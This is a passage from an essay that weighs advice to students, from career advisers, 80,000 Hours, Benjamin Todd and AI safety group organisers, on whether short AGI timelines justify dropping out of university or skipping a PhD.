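These recommendations could also conflict. A close group of people who agree about the danger may comfort a frightened member, but Banerjee had changed his mind too quickly in a similar group. McCurdy's advice to keep friends outside the movement would have been a useful addition.

### "Drop out to do what?"

Unlike the guide, Nikola Jurković discusses leaving a degree, because friends at Harvard used to ask him whether they should. He would always reply, "Drop out to do what?" If they had a full-time role in AI safety lined up, he told them to take it. If they meant to study on their own and look for a job, he hesitated to recommend leaving, since they could do both while enrolled.

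Jurković hesitated because he doubted that unstructured study is a better use of time than being enrolled, not because he thought there was plenty of time. He had short timelines himself and would probably have left if his visa had allowed it.

He also counts a place on a research fellowship such as MATS or Astra as a good enough reason to withdraw. But a MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and a student who withdraws for it could be looking for a job again in the spring, so taking leave would suit such an offer better.

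The person who posted the Forbes report on an AI safety forum in August 2025 was more cautious. Although they were friends with the students interviewed, they didn't endorse dropping out "unless you're very resilient" and have a good opportunity arranged. They didn't explain the condition about resilience, but it seems to show some concern for the student's welfare. It is also harder to check than a job offer, because a 19-year-old who has never been out of work or far from friends has little evidence of how they would cope.

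The student in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, the undergraduate due to finish in 2028, was thinking of dropping out or changing subject after seeing a prediction market put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 48%. A third adviser, who went further than the other two, would discourage "almost anyone" who wants an impactful career from leaving college without an excellent alternative. They thought effective altruists were too quick to treat education as just a signal to employers. But they had some sympathy with the student, having spent several years on a PhD that they suspected AI would soon be able to do.

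More students were asking for advice, so friends and strangers had to work out an answer, but it would be wrong to call all this a change of heart. The machine learning specialist who answered the Stanford student in November 2022 had already said that a job offer might alter the advice, and there is no sign that any of these people used to recommend leaving without one.

Some people in the field think advisers should hedge less. One writer, whose median estimate for the arrival of AGI was less than six years away, argued that advice hedged to suit other people's forecasts would be bad advice in the writer's own view. The writer compared the situation to a house with a 70% chance of being set on fire, where anyone who knows the risk should tell the people inside to leave. But the writer conceded one point to critics, replacing a phrase about people who "realize" that timelines are short with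 one about people who have short timelines.

The comparison works badly for a degree, because a student who withdraws and turns out to be in the other 30% may lose much more than the ten minutes lost by someone who leaves a house that doesn't burn. An adviser can state a forecast without hedging and still recommend a plan that allows for the forecast being wrong.

### 80,000 Hours and its forecasts

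Professional careers advisers said more openly that forecasts had changed their advice. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI in April 2025, its staff said one reason was that AGI could plausibly come much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought there was limited time to influence it before governments settled the laws. Helping people choose from a wider range of problems had been central to the organisation, but it now planned to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AI.

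The original announcement said AGI was plausible "by 2030". After January 2026 the staff changed this to "within the next decade", and explained in a note that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than half of the probability. The strategy stayed the same, but the difference is large for a student. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2025 will graduate in 2029, with almost no time to work before 2030 but up to six years before 2035.

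The announcement's advice to individuals was mild. The staff advised readers to check whether they were acting in line with their own best guess about timelines, to consider plans that would pay off sooner, and to take account of their circumstances and strengths. They still didn't think that everyone who wanted an impactful career should work on AI. A student who already has short timelines could read "pay off sooner" as advice to leave university, though the staff didn't recommend that.

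One effective altruist objected that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring its analysis finished. The critic thought a person's drive to help animals, for example, might sometimes make animal welfare the better career for them, and that an adviser should be open to finding this out. The staff accepted that they were "taking a bet" that might turn out to be wrong. A student who books a call should know about that bet, since it affects which options the adviser has studied most.

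### Todd's three scenarios

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave fuller advice in a 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, and in an interview with Qureshi (2026) recorded on 7 May. He described three scenarios for how long it will take AI to outperform people at most tasks. At one extreme AGI arrives by 2029, and at the other progress plateaus for decades. He argued that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest scenario. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior government official, so the official may have good reason to act at once while the graduate spends longer preparing.

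This differs from the organisers' guide, which also favoured people who could contribute quickly but gave lower priority to those who couldn't. Todd's approach has them prepare for the later dates. If many people are working on the problem, it makes sense for some to do this, and the youngest are the obvious candidates because they have the most to gain from training. This won't persuade someone certain that AGI will arrive by 2029, but Todd himself was less certain. He reported that forecasters he respected gave about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research during 2026.

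He also said that people with no background in AI could move into many AI-related jobs within a couple of months, including work in management, accounting, communications and policy. He suggested that newcomers start with 11 essential readings and a BlueDot course, then decide which kind of work suits them. They would next ask people at organisations they like what to do over the following three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. They would also apply widely and complete one piece of work to show employers.

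"A couple of months" is encouraging to an accountant with ten years' experience, who mostly has to learn about AI, but an undergraduate would have to learn accounting as well. Even the accountant has some reason for doubt, because other experienced professionals have found it hard to get hired. A student can still use the three-month plan to find out what employers want.

Todd was more direct about students worried about their own jobs. He saw little sense in telling a college student who could become a consultant to retrain as a plumber. The pay gap is still wide and could take many years to close, even if AI pushes office wages down and plumbers' wages up. He thought such a student should look for office work that is hard for AI, such as work that depends on social skills or managing people. He made an exception for someone already undecided between college and a trade, for whom the argument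 for a trade is now stronger.

### Degrees and PhDs in the current guides

80,000 Hours' advice on education has changed less than its strategy. As of August 2026, its *AI safety technical research* says that getting into one of the ten best machine learning PhD programmes would put a reader "on track to become a research lead". It says that a strong software engineer could apply "right now" for jobs carrying out experiments, even without a background in machine learning. The July 2023 version also separated people who lead research from those who carry it out, said that leading was probably the more impactful role, and said that professors definitely need a PhD. Shorter forecasts over those three years don't seem to have made 80,000 Hours value doctoral training less for people who could lead research.

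80,000 Hours' advice to undergraduates has always allowed for doing less coursework. Its *Case study*, an older page on whether to finish a degree, appears beside advice that people who want a research career should aim for academic success. Everyone else is advised to get "good enough" grades, around a 3.4 average in the United States, which would leave time to learn useful skills and do something impressive. 80,000 Hours' *College advice* (March 2026) says many employers are satisfied with anything over 3.0. It describes the credential as the main benefit of studying hard, and recommends internships and side projects to students who don't need top grades. This is close to what Jurković did at Harvard, and it lets students act on short timelines without leaving university.

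People in the field give conflicting advice on PhDs. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, which draws on experience of a German programme, warns that many papers never influence the companies or officials they were meant to reach. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that early-career researchers undervalue doctorates and that the usual alternatives are worse at training people to lead. But it also says that most jobs in the field don't require a PhD, and that someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer should join a good team and start work.

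Another adviser objected to treating a PhD as a delay of five or six years before a career begins. Doctoral students publish research, so a PhD is more like a junior research job, although the first year or two of an American PhD may be mostly classes. In the worked example, a student who produces more while enrolled has less to gain by leaving. The argument from short timelines is therefore weaker for a doctoral student than for a first-year undergraduate, who will usually produce less safety research while enrolled.

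All three of these arguments are about training and what the research achieves. Forecasts and burnout play little part in them.

### What groups tell students now

Most organisers of AI safety groups now get their support from Kairos, which provides mentors, money, workshops and, according to Kairos, dozens of articles on how to build and run a group. Its 2025 announcement explains budgets and payment cards at some length, but doesn't say what an organiser should tell a member who wants to leave a degree. Kairos may cover this in private mentoring, but a public answer would be more useful because any organiser could face the question.

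*Are we cooked?* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student's diary, describes a three-day workshop that the MIT and Harvard AI safety groups held away from campus in late March 2026. The groups paid most people's costs. On the flight there, the student wrote down their existing views, including that the world wouldn't end in five years, so students shouldn't drop out and should "build solid foundations". At the workshop, speakers and guests kept returning to the idea that AI might automate research within two or three years. The student had always wanted an academic career and hadn't expected much opposition to it, but people there asked whether it would have enough impact.

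The setting resembled Banerjee's retreat. On the second day the student talked and thought about AI from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day, then caught a cold. The student felt alone for a few days afterwards, and learned that other people who go to such workshops feel the same.

The advice was more varied than Banerjee's. David Bau, the only academic on the second day's programme, told the student to treat a PhD as something a person does once, and to start only when they felt there was something they had to teach others. Researchers from Redwood and METR also spoke. The student went home taking short timelines more seriously but still intending to go to graduate school, perhaps after some time in industry or at a nonprofit. They planned to keep building a strong foundation in mathematics and computer science and to do more outside research.

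This is one person's account, and they arrived with firm opinions. Someone with no view on academia might have been easier to persuade. But the account shows that a student can attend an intense event full of people with short timelines, argue with them on the bus home, and keep their plans.

### A second-year student with no offer

Suppose an American student is in the autumn of their second year of college, has taken introductory programming and statistics, and will graduate in spring 2029. They expect AI to take over safety research quite soon. They have no job offer and want to know whether to leave.

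| Adviser | Should the student leave now? | What to do this year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' guide, 2025 | Doesn't say | Judge whether they could do useful research within three years, and try governance if not |
| Jurković | He would hesitate | Keep learning and applying while enrolled |
| Person who shared the Forbes report | No | Look for a good opportunity first |
| Reply to the student due to finish in 2028 | No | Stay unless an excellent alternative appears |
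| 80,000 Hours' education pages | Don't say | Get good enough grades and do internships or projects, or aim for top grades if set on research |
| Todd | Doesn't say | Read, talk to employers, apply widely and finish one project |

The student can follow nearly all of this without leaving. Todd's three-month plan takes about 100 hours, at eight hours a week. Most full-time students could find that time by dropping a club or choosing an easier elective.

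The advice conflicts over grades. A student who wants to lead research needs an academic record that will get them into a strong PhD programme, so they can't avoid hard courses as much as Jurković did. Someone who would rather run operations at a nonprofit needs to pass and to show that they have organised things. Students should therefore decide what kind of work they want before deciding how much coursework to cut.

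This student could be worse off under the organisers' guide than in 2023. A group that follows it will spend more time on graduate students, and the main funder no longer pays undergraduates to organise. The student may have to ask for a mentor, whereas an organiser would once have approached them.

The answers would change if the student had an offer. Jurković would say yes to a permanent job and probably to a fellowship, while the person who shared the Forbes report would also want to know how the student copes with setbacks. A leave of absence is enough for a 12-week fellowship.

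A student who gets no offer has less reason each year to leave without one, even if their forecast stays the same. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the student has a 50% chance of finding a role. With two and a half years of study left, withdrawing beats staying only if AI takes over safety research within about 3.8 years, or by autumn 2030. In spring 2028, with one year left, the takeover would have to come within about 1.5 years, or by late 2029. A student who expects it in spring 2030 would therefore do slightly better to withdraw today than to stay, but by spring 2028 would do better to finish. On either date, applying while enrolled and leaving only for an offer would do at least as well as withdrawing.
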